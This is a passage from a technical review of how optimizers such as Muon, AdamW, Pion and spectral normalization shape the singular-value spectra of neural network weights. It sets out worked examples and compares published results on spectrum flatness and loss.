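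A gradient also usually shrinks once the network has fitted the pattern behind it. In the example with the target (20, 3, 1), the smaller modes stop growing at 3 and 1 because their gradients reach zero there. The data then determine the final singular values, and Muon's equal-sized updates across modes affect only how quickly training reaches them.

Kang and colleagues found this pattern in a simple model that learns a target matrix as a product of two factors. The target's singular values were 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. With Muon-like updates, all five singular values of the product grew at nearly the same rate, so the smallest reached its target first, whereas with plain gradient descent the largest grew first. Both methods end with the same spectrum if training runs until the fit is complete, but Muon's spectrum is flatter if training stops early.

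### A theory of when the spectrum flattens

In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) derive a condition for the spectrum to flatten in a linear regression problem with fewer measurements than unknowns. Many matrices W fit the data exactly in this problem, and the spectrum of the solution depends on the optimizer.

Their main theorem describes an idealized process. At each moment, it moves W against its own polar factor, then removes any part of the move that would spoil the fit. The singular values change at the rate

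dσᵢ/dt = −ηαᵢ,

where αᵢ is the fraction of the singular vector uᵢ's squared length that lies in directions the data don't measure. (In this problem, the u's are on the input side.) If αᵢ = 0, the data fix the mode completely and it keeps its size. If αᵢ = 1, the data don't constrain it and it shrinks at full speed. No singular value can grow.

To measure shape, Beneventano and colleagues divide each singular value by the square root of the sum of squares, which gives σ̃ᵢ. For a matrix of rank r, they define

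qᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1/(σ̃ᵢ + σ̃ⱼ) − (r(r − 1)/2)σ̃ᵢ,

which is lowest for the largest modes. By their measure, the spectrum flattens when α₁q₁ + … + αᵣqᵣ is negative. In other words, the large modes must shrink fast enough compared with the small ones.

For the singular values (3, 1, 1), the q's are about −1.06, 1.58 and 1.58. If all three modes shrink at full speed, the sum is 2.11, which is positive, so the spectrum becomes more concentrated. After each value has fallen by 0.1, for example, the values are (2.9, 0.9, 0.9), and the ratio of largest to smallest has risen from 3 to 3.22. If the two small modes shrink at equal speeds, the spectrum flattens only when the large mode shrinks more than three times as fast as either of them. (The theorem requires distinct singular values, but slightly separating the two 1s barely changes these numbers.)

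So even in this theory, Muon has no general tendency to flatten weights. Flattening requires that the data constrain the largest modes less than the small ones. This condition can easily fail if the largest modes are mainly the ones that fit the data.

#### The alignment assumption

The theorem uses W's own polar factor, but Muon uses the polar factor of the momentum matrix. To connect the two, Beneventano and colleagues assume "shared frames", meaning that the gradient has the same singular vectors as W, which makes the two polar factors equal. If they differ by a small amount δ, the predicted rate of change of each singular value is off by at most ηδ.

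This assumption also fixes the signs, so every step lowers all the singular values. It matches the shrinking column of the aligned example, where Muon concentrated the spectrum by taking the singular values from (10, 1) to (9.5, 0.5). It doesn't describe the early growth of weights from small starting values, when adding the same amount to every singular value flattens the spectrum.

Beneventano and colleagues report that the difference δ stayed below 0.05 after a short initial phase in small problems where the network recovered a matrix from random measurements, but the figure that should show δ is an empty placeholder. In ten of these problems, Muon's solutions had nuclear norms 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible for a matrix that fits the data, and their spectra were flatter than those of the minimum-norm solutions. These results are evidence against the idea that Muon minimizes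 the nuclear norm, but they don't test the theorem directly, because its exact formula doesn't apply to random measurements of this kind.

#### An AI-written paper

According to the paper, its human authors wrote only the section on how they produced it. An AI system called pAI/MSc generated the ideas, proofs and experiments from an initial prompt, and the authors reviewed its output over five rounds. They say they checked the theorem statements, proofs and experimental logs, and they ask other researchers to look for errors.

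The paper has errors besides the empty figure. The abstract mentions a theorem that Muon's update increases the entropy of the spectrum the most in one step, but the body contains no such theorem. The introduction describes the main theorem as dependent on shared frames, but it is not. The formula for dσᵢ/dt is easier to trust because it follows directly from the first-order rule for how a small update changes singular values. The experimental results need independent replication.

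### Fractional powers between Muon and gradient descent

Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, developed an optimizer that flattens the update spectrum only partly. If the gradient has singular values sᵢ, the update has singular values sᵢᵖ, with the same singular vectors. Setting p = 0 gives Muon and p = 1 gives gradient descent. In the aligned example, with W at (10, 1), the gradient at (5, 0.1) and an enlarging step of 0.5, the result changes gradually with p:

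| p | Update singular values | New weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Muon) | 1, 1 | (10.5, 1.5) | 7.0 |
| 1/3 | 1.71, 0.46 | (10.86, 1.23) | 8.8 |
| 1/2 | 2.24, 0.32 | (11.12, 1.16) | 9.6 |
| 1 (gradient descent) | 5, 0.1 | (12.5, 1.05) | 11.9 |

For p between 0 (Muon) and 1 (SGD), a large singular value reflects both how persistent the gradient was and how strong it was. In the steady-push calculation, gradients of strength 5 and 0.1 produce singular values of 10 and 10 under Muon, 17 and 4.6 with p = 1/3, and 50 and 1 under SGD.

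Dong and Sawin prove that repeatedly applying one fixed polynomial, as Newton–Schulz does, can't produce a fractional power. Their method therefore reuses the original gradient in every round. For p = 1/3, each round changes a singular value from x to x + c(s − x³), where s is the original value and c is a constant. The value stops changing when x³ = s.

They tested p = 1/3 mostly in fine-tuning. Llama3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, was fine-tuned with p = 1/3 on school mathematics problems and solved 48.3 percent of the test problems within eight attempts, compared with 46.4 percent for AdamW and 41.8 percent for Muon. Muon also did worst on a model that they had pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't fully explain its lower score. In pretraining, however, they report that the fully flat update did better.

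## How spectral normalization and fixed-spectrum training constrain singular values

Muon with weight decay limits the largest singular value only indirectly, through the size of its updates. Other methods constrain the weights' singular values directly. Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, capping lowers only the values above a limit, and fixed-spectrum training keeps every value where it started. A language model trained with its singular values fixed at their random starting values came close to the loss reached with Muon.

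### Dividing by the largest singular value

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced the method for training image generators. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training can stall or become unstable if the discriminator's output changes too sharply with its input. With common activation functions such as ReLU, a network can magnify the difference between two inputs by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Miyato and colleagues therefore set each layer's spectral norm to 1 by using

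W̄ = W/σ₁

in place of W. The optimizer still stores and updates W, but the network computes its outputs with W̄.

Computing σ₁ exactly at every training step would be slow, so spectral normalization estimates it by power iteration. Starting from a random vector u, each round scales Wᵀu to length one to get v, then scales Wv to length one to get a new u. The estimate is uᵀWv. If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1 and u starts as an equal mix of the four left singular vectors, the first round gives 3.53 and the second 3.98. Because W changes little between training steps, one round per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's u.

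The estimate of σ₁ can never exceed the true value, so any error leaves the normalized matrix with a spectral norm slightly above 1. Miyato and colleagues measured norms between about 1 and 1.05 for most layers, though two of the seven layers deviated more early in training.

### The gradient through the division

Dividing by σ₁ also changes how W learns, because σ₁ itself depends on W. Let Ḡ be the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄. If W changes by a small matrix E, σ₁ changes by u₁ᵀEv₁, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to W:

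(1/σ₁)(Ḡ − c·u₁v₁ᵀ), where c is the sum of the products of matching entries of Ḡ and W̄.

The extra term acts only on the top mode. Miyato and colleagues interpret it as a penalty whose strength adapts to the data, and they argue that it keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

Writing ḡᵢᵢ = uᵢᵀḠvᵢ makes the effect on each singular value explicit. The number c contains ḡ₁₁ itself, which cancels the ḡ₁₁ in the first term. To first order, an SGD step therefore changes

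- σ₁ by (η/σ₁²)(σ₂ḡ₂₂ + … + σₙḡₙₙ), and
- every other σᵢ by −(η/σ₁)ḡᵢᵢ.

So a gradient that would enlarge only the top mode has no effect. In the table, W starts at (4, 2, 1, 1), η is 0.4, and each nonzero ḡᵢᵢ is 1 or −1.

| Change in W̄ that would lower the loss | W after the step | W̄ after the step | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger top value | (4, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.375 |
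| Larger values in all four modes | (3.9, 2.1, 1.1, 1.1) | (1, 0.54, 0.28, 0.28) | 1.45 |
| Smaller values in the last three modes | (4.1, 1.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (1, 0.46, 0.22, 0.22) | 1.31 |

The second row matches the argument about sensitivity, since the top mode shrinks relative to the others. The third row shows that the spectrum can still become more concentrated if fitting the data shrinks the smaller modes. The exact cancellation also requires SGD, whereas Miyato and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

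### Learned gains and the stored matrix

A fixed spectral norm of 1 can be too restrictive for a layer that needs to amplify its input. Miyato and colleagues suggested making the norm a separate trainable number. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) uses this idea in every linear layer of a transformer, multiplying the layer's input by γW/σ₁, where γ is a learned gain.

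The paper studies how attention can become so concentrated on a few positions that training turns unstable. It measures this concentration by the entropy of the attention weights and proves a lower bound on the entropy that falls exponentially as the spectral norm of the attention scores grows. In its experiments, spectral normalization with the gain kept the entropy from collapsing.

With the gain γ, the layer can still compute everything it could without normalization, because setting γ = σ₁ gives back W exactly. The parameterization changes training, because γ alone now sets the layer's overall scale, while W sets the singular vectors and the ratios between singular values.

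Suppose a spectrally normalized layer stores a matrix W with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1) and multiplies the normalized matrix by a scale γ = 3. The spectral norm is then 4 for the stored matrix, 1 for the normalized matrix, and 3 for the matrix the layer applies. The stored matrix's spectral norm does not affect the output and, as with a normalization layer directly after W, mostly reflects weight decay and the learning rate. A published spectral norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which matrix the researchers measured.

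Stable rank and effective rank are the same for all three, because the matrices differ only by a constant factor. This is not true of weight normalization, an older method that scales each row of W to length one. Rescaling a single row of W changes the shape of the stored matrix's spectrum but not the outputs, as with batch normalization. Miyato and colleagues compared the spectra left by spectral and weight normalization, and stated that they used the normalized matrices for both.

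### How constraints shaped the discriminator's spectra

That comparison covered spectral normalization, weight normalization without its usual learned gains, and weight clipping, which limits the size of each entry. In the first five layers of the discriminator, weight normalization and clipping left a few dominant singular values, while spectral normalization left a broader spectrum.

Miyato and colleagues had predicted from the constraints that weight normalization would favor a few large singular values and spectral normalization would not. Weight normalization fixes the sum of the squared singular values at the number of rows. With four rows, the singular values can be (1, 1, 1, 1), which preserves the strength of every direction, or (2, 0, 0, 0), which doubles one direction and removes the rest. A discriminator that benefits from a stronger response in one direction must therefore weaken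 its response in others. Spectral normalization fixes only the largest singular value, at 1, so a matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) responds as strongly to its top direction as one with (1, 0, 0, 0), and the discriminator can use the other directions without weakening that response.

Spectral normalization also produced better images, so the discriminators differed in what they had learned as well as in their spectra. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its inception score (an automatic rating of image quality; higher is better) was 7.42, compared with 6.84 for weight normalization and 6.41 for clipping.

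A fourth method, orthonormal regularization, penalizes every singular value for differing from 1 and so pushes the spectrum to be flat. It scored 7.40 on CIFAR-10, practically the same as spectral normalization, which leaves the shape free. This is only a similarity in benchmark scores, and it did not hold up everywhere:

- With a residual network in place of the standard one, orthonormal regularization scored 7.92 and spectral normalization 8.22.
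- When Miyato and colleagues widened the discriminator's layers on another image collection, orthonormal regularization got worse, while spectral normalization did not. They suggest that a flat spectrum forces the network to use directions it does not need.

### Capping the largest values

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value keeps the ratios between its singular values the same. Capping the singular values at 2 changes those ratios, because it lowers values above 2 to 2 and leaves the rest unchanged.

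| | Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank, plain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2, 1, 1) | 1.375 | 3.36 |
| Divided by 4 | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.375 | 3.36 |
| Capped at 2 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 3.78 |

The cap also makes the first two modes equal in size, though the first was twice as large as the second in the original matrix.

If the only aim is to meet a limit on the spectral norm, capping the singular values changes the matrix less than dividing the whole matrix does. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) proves that capping gives the closest matrix within the limit, measured by the squared differences between entries, and describes division as an approximation to it. For example, to reduce the spectral norm of a matrix with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1) to 2, division gives (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), while capping gives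 (2, 2, 1, 1). The Frobenius distance from the original is 2.35 for division and 2 for capping.

Miyato and colleagues rejected capping singular values because it requires a full singular value decomposition. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) avoids the decomposition with a "soft cap", which approximates the cap by applying polynomials to the weight matrix, much as Muon applies them to its momentum matrix. The polynomials change all the singular values at once.

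The paper also tests a rule that needs less computation, called the spectral hammer, which finds the largest singular value at each step and sets it to the limit. On (4, 3, 1, 1) with a limit of 2, the hammer gives (2, 3, 1, 1), so it needs another step to lower the 3 to 2. If all the values are below the limit, it raises the largest one to the limit.

In the paper's experiments, Muon worked best with the soft cap or spectral normalization. For Adam, only the hammer combined competitive performance with a tight limit. One possible reason is that Muon's flat update can push many singular values past the limit in the same step, while Adam's updates are often dominated by a few modes. With these weight constraints, transformers with 145 million parameters performed competitively without layer normalization, so limiting the weights can replace at least part of what layer normalization does to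 keep signals in range.

### Training with the initial spectrum

*Pion* takes the constraint to its extreme by never changing a singular value. Given the gradient G, it forms two antisymmetric matrices,

A = GWᵀ − WGᵀ and B = WᵀG − GᵀW,

and replaces W with exp(−ηA)·W·exp(−ηB). The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is a rotation, so the step only turns the singular vectors. In practice, the optimizer adds momentum, alternates between the two sides and approximates the exponential by its first terms up to the square. The approximation kept the final spectrum close to the initial one in a model with 60 million parameters.

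The main test trained a LLaMA-style model with 1.3 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of web text.

| | Validation loss | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.7225 | 46.34 |
| Pion | 2.7350 | 47.69 |

Pion's loss was 0.0125 higher than Muon's, which makes its perplexity about 1.3 percent higher. AdamW's loss was substantially higher than both. Pion had a better benchmark average than Muon, but more than half of the difference came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where Pion scored 6 points higher.

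A model whose weight spectra did not depend on the training data reached a loss almost as low as one whose spectra were free to change, though the two compute different functions. Its loss was also lower than that of a model trained with AdamW.

In principle, the constraint can make training stop at a point where no rotation lowers the loss, even though the gradient is not zero. In *Pion*'s example, the loss is half the squared distance between W and a target matrix that is twice the identity, and W starts at the identity. Doubling W would bring the loss to zero, but any rotation increases it, so W stays at the identity.

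The learned gains in a language model's normalization layers can partly compensate for this limit by changing how strongly the next matrix acts on each input coordinate. But *Pion* also trained a 60-million-parameter model with every normalization layer removed, and the run stayed stable and converged over 9.6 billion tokens. AdamW and Muon both failed in this setting when their gradients overflowed.

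#### What a fixed spectrum says about importance

In a model trained with a fixed spectrum, the singular values are those of a random matrix. If one singular value is twice another, that ratio was set before training, so it cannot show that the data made one mode twice as important as the other.

Their order may still be informative, because training can rotate the largest modes towards the most useful directions. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to a target with singular values (3, 2.9, 0.1), and W's singular values are fixed at (2, 1, 0.5). The best W has the target's singular vectors in the same order, as Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, prove for any fixed spectrum. The harm from removing each mode is then easy to calculate:

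| Target value | Fixed value in W | Increase in loss when the mode is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.075 |

The largest mode is the most important, but the fixed singular values exaggerate the difference between the first two directions. The target gives those directions almost equal weight. The third mode is harmful because its singular value is five times too large for its direction, and training could not shrink it. In real networks, even the order of the singular values may not match the modes' order of importance, because a layer's inputs are stronger in some directions than in others.

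### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Some training leaves the spectrum almost unchanged without any constraint. Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model generates answers and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers.

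One measure of spectral change starts with the differences between a weight matrix's old and new singular values. The square root of the sum of their squares equals the Frobenius distance from the new matrix to the nearest matrix with the old singular values. Dividing this distance by the Frobenius norm of the total weight change gives the share of the change that requires different singular values.

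They applied the measure to two training stages of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning first turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and more than 3,000 updates of reinforcement learning then turned that model into another reasoning model.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in singular values, as a share of the change in weights | 32% | 2% |
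| Squared change in spectrum-changing directions, relative to an undirected change | 89 to 1,364 times | 1.02 to 1.35 times |

The second row does not support the impression from the first that reinforcement learning avoids changing the spectrum. By Li and colleagues' rule, even a random change to a square matrix between 1,500 and 4,000 wide gives a share of only 2.6 to 1.6 percent. Zhu and colleagues measured about the same share, and they caution that their result shows no strong preference for preserving the spectrum. Checkpoints from a separate run on a 4-billion-parameter model also gave a share of about 1.6 percent.

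Supervised fine-tuning is the unusual case here, with changes far more concentrated on the singular values than chance would produce. But the two stages started from different weights and used different data, so the training method may not fully explain the contrast. Zhu and colleagues describe the supervised stage as a substantial contraction of the spectrum, though some of this change may be in size rather than shape. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, since in Li and colleagues' fine-tuned language models the singular values' share of the change was only 3 to 4 percent for most methods.

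#### Whether the small changes matter

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the small change in singular values was necessary for what the model learned. After reinforcement learning, they restored the original singular values but kept the new singular vectors, and the model retained most of its gains. Combining the new singular values with the original vectors did not produce comparable gains, and neither did training the singular values alone.

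They then built an optimizer, ISO-AdamW, that applies AdamW to the singular vectors and holds the singular values fixed. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 29.4 percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. A version that also trained the singular values averaged 29.6 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs in a similar setup. But the second version changed its singular values by only 0.0065 percent, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a larger change. All of these tests also started from a pretrained model, so earlier training had already shaped the singular values.

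ISO-AdamW beat the best AdamW run by 1.2 points on this model and by 2.2 points on one with 4 billion parameters. Both figures are corrected from an earlier version of the paper, in which the ISO-AdamW runs also used a learning-rate adjustment intended for Muon.

Fixing the spectrum is not enough to explain ISO-AdamW's advantage, because Pion fixes it too. *Pion* reports higher accuracy than AdamW in reinforcement learning, but when Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates for AdamW, its best run outperformed Pion. On the 4-billion-parameter model, Pion also finished 2.2 points below ISO-AdamW, although Zhu and colleagues tested Pion there only at its published learning rate. Pion and ISO-AdamW started from the same weights and preserved the same singular values, so the difference in accuracy came from how they moved the singular vectors.

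## What spectra look like under AdamW and Muon, and whether loss follows them

When researchers train the same model with AdamW and with Muon, they nearly always find flatter weight spectra under Muon, though still far from flat. Loss is only loosely related to the flatness of the spectrum. One variant of Muon kept the flatter spectra but ended with a slightly higher loss than AdamW. Flatter spectra tend to accompany better learning of rare facts, which may not show up in the average loss.

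### Comparisons in language models

In the largest comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon and a second model, Moonlight-A, with AdamW and otherwise the same settings. They compared the two over the first 1.2 trillion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

Their measure is the entropy of the squared singular values, divided by the largest possible entropy. A flat spectrum scores 1, and the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1) scores 0.59. Muon's average score was higher than AdamW's in all six groups of matrices at every checkpoint, and after 1.2 trillion tokens its score was higher in over 90 percent of the individual matrices. The gap was widest in the routers, which choose which sub-networks process each token. For a matrix with 2,048 singular values, a score 0.05 higher means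 that the effective rank, computed from the squared singular values, is 46 percent higher.

Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on FineWeb and averaged their results over ten random seeds. They measured the spectra in four ways, all using squared singular values: normalized entropy, effective rank, the share of the total in the largest few values, and the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile. Muon's spectra were much flatter than Adam's from the start of training and hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's fluctuated during training and depended heavily on the seed.

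*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports measurements of GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The spectral values are averages over all the linear layers.

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 65.75 | 114.72 |
| Singular sparsity | 0.837 | 0.875 |
| Validation loss | 3.010 | 2.974 |

Singular sparsity is the mean singular value divided by the root-mean-square singular value. Despite its name, it is higher for flatter spectra, and it equals 1 when all the singular values are the same.

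Qu and colleagues trained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens and found a notably higher stable rank under Muon in the query, key and value matrices. Goyal and Ramkumar also measured how the part of each update that changes singular values was divided among the modes of the weight matrix. The shares were nearly equal under Muon but highest for the largest modes under AdamW. AdamW therefore acts most on modes that are already large, which helps explain why its spectra are more concentrated.

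### How the measure changes the size of the gap

In GPT-2 small, the stable rank is 74 percent higher under Muon, but the singular sparsity is less than 5 percent higher. These figures describe the same matrices. Stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, as two spectra with 768 values (the maximum for a layer in GPT-2 small) show:

| Spectrum | Stable rank | Singular sparsity |
|---|---|---|
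| One value of 3.43, the rest 1 | 66 | 0.996 |
| One value of 2.59, the rest 1 | 115 | 0.998 |

Lowering just one singular value reproduces the whole gap in stable rank but barely changes singular sparsity. Singular sparsity also rose in the real models, so the rest of their spectrum must differ a little too. However, a square matrix of random numbers already has a singular sparsity of about 0.85, so this measure hardly separates trained weights from random ones.

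In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) conclude that Muon's weights have a pronounced low-rank structure, which at first seems to contradict the other papers. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer language model, on 16.8 billion tokens and divided each matrix's stable rank by the largest value possible. Muon's feed-forward matrices had a somewhat higher stable rank than AdamW's, but it was still far below the maximum. AdamW's stable rank dropped sharply at the start of training and then levelled off, while Muon's stayed high for a few hundred steps before it settled.

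They found similarly low values in the public weights of Moonlight and of Kimi K2, a larger model also trained with Muon. Although each Muon update has nearly equal singular values, low values would be expected in the weights if steady gradient directions add up over many steps while noisy ones partly cancel.

"Flatter than AdamW's" and "low-rank" can both be true because they use different reference points:

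| Matrix | Stable rank as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Flat spectrum | 1 |
| Random, three times as long as wide | 0.40 |
| Random, square | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 small with Muon, average | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small with AdamW, average | 0.09 |

Even random matrices have shares well below 1, so a low share alone is not evidence of learning. Both trained models, however, have lower shares than the random matrices.

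Dolatabadi and colleagues infer from the low stable rank that a few modes can approximate these matrices accurately. Their compression tests support this at moderate compression rates, but a low stable rank alone doesn't establish it. The made-up spectrum with one singular value of 3.43 has a stable rank of 66, yet its best approximation with 100 modes misses 86 percent of the sum of squared singular values.

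### Small language models, images and 3D shapes

AdamW does not always concentrate the spectrum. Beneventano and colleagues trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with three runs for each optimizer. On Shakespeare, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. On CIFAR-10, both optimizers preserved the stable rank, and AdamW performed better.

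They matched the architecture and the training budget but caution that the experiment does not isolate the type of data as the cause. The frequency of the training targets may matter, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, while some characters and words in a text are far more common than others. The experiment did not test this.

They also trained a language model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText for 5,000 steps, once with each optimizer. The entropy of the plain singular values was higher under Muon in every type of attention matrix and at every checkpoint. The average difference was 0.38, which corresponds to a 46 percent higher effective rank. In the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values, the effective rank was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW.

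The absolute values from Beneventano and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those from Liu, Wang and Zhang, who trained a model of about the same size on the same text. The plain effective rank of a matrix is always at least the number of singular values times the square of the singular sparsity. With 768 singular values, Liu, Wang and Zhang's averages for GPT-2 small imply an effective rank of at least 588 under Muon and 538 under AdamW. The Muon figure is about ten times the 58.0 that Beneventano and colleagues report. The one matrix type they measured may be unusual, or they may have defined effective rank differently. An AI system produced their experiments, so an error is also possible. The direction of the difference between Muon and AdamW agrees with other groups' results, but I would not rely on its size until someone repeats the run.

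Stupariu and Manolache compared Adam and Muon on ModelNet40, a task in which networks recognize 3D objects from points on their surfaces. In all three architectures they tested, stable rank and effective rank (plain values) were higher under Muon in most layers. In EGNN, a network whose design accounts for rotations and shifts of the object, both were higher in every layer. So Muon's spectra can be flatter than Adam's outside language too, although lower ranks under Adam do not amount to the collapse that Beneventano and colleagues saw on Shakespeare.

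### Performance in the same comparisons

Most of these comparisons do not hold performance fixed:

| Comparison | Performance with Adam or AdamW | Performance with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Moonlight | 29.3 on a coding test | 37.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 160 million parameters | Loss 3.924 | Loss 3.565 |
| Liu, Wang and Zhang, GPT-2 small | Loss 3.010 | Loss 2.974 |
| Stupariu and Manolache, EGNN | 76.9% accuracy | 82.1% accuracy |
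| Qu and colleagues, 561 million parameters | Similar benchmark scores | Similar benchmark scores |

Moonlight also did better than its AdamW-trained counterpart on ten of eleven benchmarks. This table doesn't establish that flatter weights lower the loss, because Muon changes the whole course of training, which could produce both the flatter weights and the lower loss. To test whether one causes the other, researchers need to change the optimizer in ways that stop the spectrum and the loss from changing together.

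### Flattening only part of the update

Goyal and Ramkumar built such an optimizer, Spectrally Targeted Muon, which sets only some of the momentum matrix's singular values to one and leaves the others unchanged. The top-targeted version raises the values above a threshold τ, and the bottom-targeted version raises those below it.

Suppose that the momentum matrix has singular values 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005, and τ is 0.001.

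| Optimizer | Singular values of the update |
|---|---|
| Muon | 1, 1, 1 |
| Top-targeted | 1, 1, 0.0005 |
| Bottom-targeted | 0.01, 0.002, 1 |

The method separates the singular values of the momentum matrix M that are above a threshold τ from those below it, without computing a singular value decomposition. It subtracts τ² from the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which are the squared singular values of M, so the result is positive for singular values above τ and negative for those below. A Newton–Schulz iteration then turns the positive numbers into 1 and the negative numbers into −1, and the method uses these signs to build a projection onto each group of directions.

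In language models, all the momentum singular values were far below one, so the weights barely change along a direction whose singular value the method leaves unchanged. In the example, the bottom-targeted update moves the weights a hundredth as far along the strongest direction as Muon would.

Goyal and Ramkumar trained a 12-layer, 768-wide model on 0.8 billion tokens of FineWeb for 1,530 steps. They ran three seeds for Muon and for each targeted version, and two for AdamW. They plotted the effective rank of the weights but did not print the values, so the table describes it only as high or low.

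| Optimizer | Validation loss | Effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.280 | High |
| Bottom-targeted, τ = 0.003 | 3.309 | High |
| AdamW with warmup | 3.396 | Low |
| Bottom-targeted, τ = 0.001 | 3.409 | High |
| Top-targeted, τ = 0.0001 | 3.425 | Low |
| Bottom-targeted, τ = 0.0004 | 3.633 | High, but some matrices barely trained |
| Top-targeted, τ = 0.003 | 3.875 | Low |

The most useful comparison is between AdamW with warmup (raising the learning rate gradually at the start) and the bottom-targeted version with τ = 0.001. AdamW's weights have a much lower effective rank, but its loss is only 0.013 lower. That difference is larger than the spread between seeds, but two or three seeds are too few to give it much weight. The comparison does show that nearly equal losses can go with very different spectra.

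The bottom-targeted runs with τ of 0.0004 or less are weaker evidence. In those runs, the output matrices of the feed-forward layers hardly trained, and at least one seed at each threshold had a loss spike. Effective rank ignores a matrix's scale, so even a barely trained matrix can have a high effective rank. These runs therefore don't show that a well-trained network with flat spectra can have a loss of 3.6 or 3.8.

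Warmup is a smaller example of loss not following the spectrum. It raised Muon's loss from 3.280 to 3.309 without changing the structure of the weights. With AdamW, it raised the effective rank and lowered the loss from 3.468 to 3.396.

Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that training the many weak directions of the momentum lowers the loss, and that keeping the weight spectrum flat is easy but doesn't drive the improvement. The bottom-targeted version with τ = 0.003 came within 0.03 of Muon's loss, although the directions it raised held only about 13 percent of the momentum's squared size. The top-targeted versions raised directions that held up to 96 percent and did much worse.

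Their results from training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs per variant, were consistent with this. Most of the important momentum values were above one, so flattening them meant shrinking them. With τ at 1 or below, the top-targeted version was as accurate as Muon. Accuracy fell at τ = 5 and again at τ = 10, but the final weight spectra at high thresholds were still much more even than SGD's.

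Each of these experiments changed something besides the weight spectrum. A bottom-targeted update, for example, also stops the strongest directions from learning, which could raise the loss even if the spectrum is flat. The results still show that a flat spectrum is not enough to reach Muon's loss, and that low-rank weights can reach a reasonably good one. Pion kept the random initial spectrum throughout training and came close to Muon's loss, which also suggests that a good loss does not require one particular spectrum.

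### Concentrating the weights without losing performance

Dolatabadi and colleagues instead concentrated the spectrum in fewer directions. Their optimizer, NuMuon, keeps only the k strongest directions of the momentum and sets their singular values to one. In models with 0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters, the weights had a lower stable rank than under Muon, and performance was comparable.

This seems to conflict with the poor results of top-targeting, which also favors the strongest directions. The difference may come from how each method chooses directions. NuMuon picks k directions in every matrix, so every matrix trains. For top-targeting, Goyal and Ramkumar used one fixed threshold for the whole network. If all of a matrix's momentum values were below the threshold, the matrix received only its tiny raw momentum and almost stopped learning. At the higher thresholds, this happened in most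 of the deeper layers.

If so, much of the harm from top-targeting came from leaving whole matrices untrained rather than from the low rank of the weights. A direct test would use the same k in every matrix under both methods.

### Random update spectra

In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) asked whether an update needs a flat spectrum. They designed two optimizers, Freon and Kaon.

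Like Dong and Sawin's Muon^p, Freon raises each singular value of the gradient to a power. Freon also allows negative powers, which give weak directions larger steps than strong ones. With a power of −1/3, singular values of 8 and 1 become 0.5 and 1, up to a common scale factor. Freon with this power closely matched Muon's loss in a GPT-2 model trained on 118 million tokens.

Kaon makes the singular values practically random. It repeatedly replaces each value x with 4.1x(1 − x²)², a formula chosen because it quickly amplifies tiny differences in x. After three rounds, a value of 0.30 becomes 0.02 and a value of 0.35 becomes 0.82. After Shumaylov and colleagues had tuned the learning rates, Kaon also closely matched Muon in a NanoGPT model, averaged over three seeds.

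They also tried SGD with the largest singular values of each gradient set to zero. This did better than ordinary SGD but worse than Muon, so reducing the strongest directions helps but isn't enough. This fits Goyal and Ramkumar's finding that weak directions need to be amplified.

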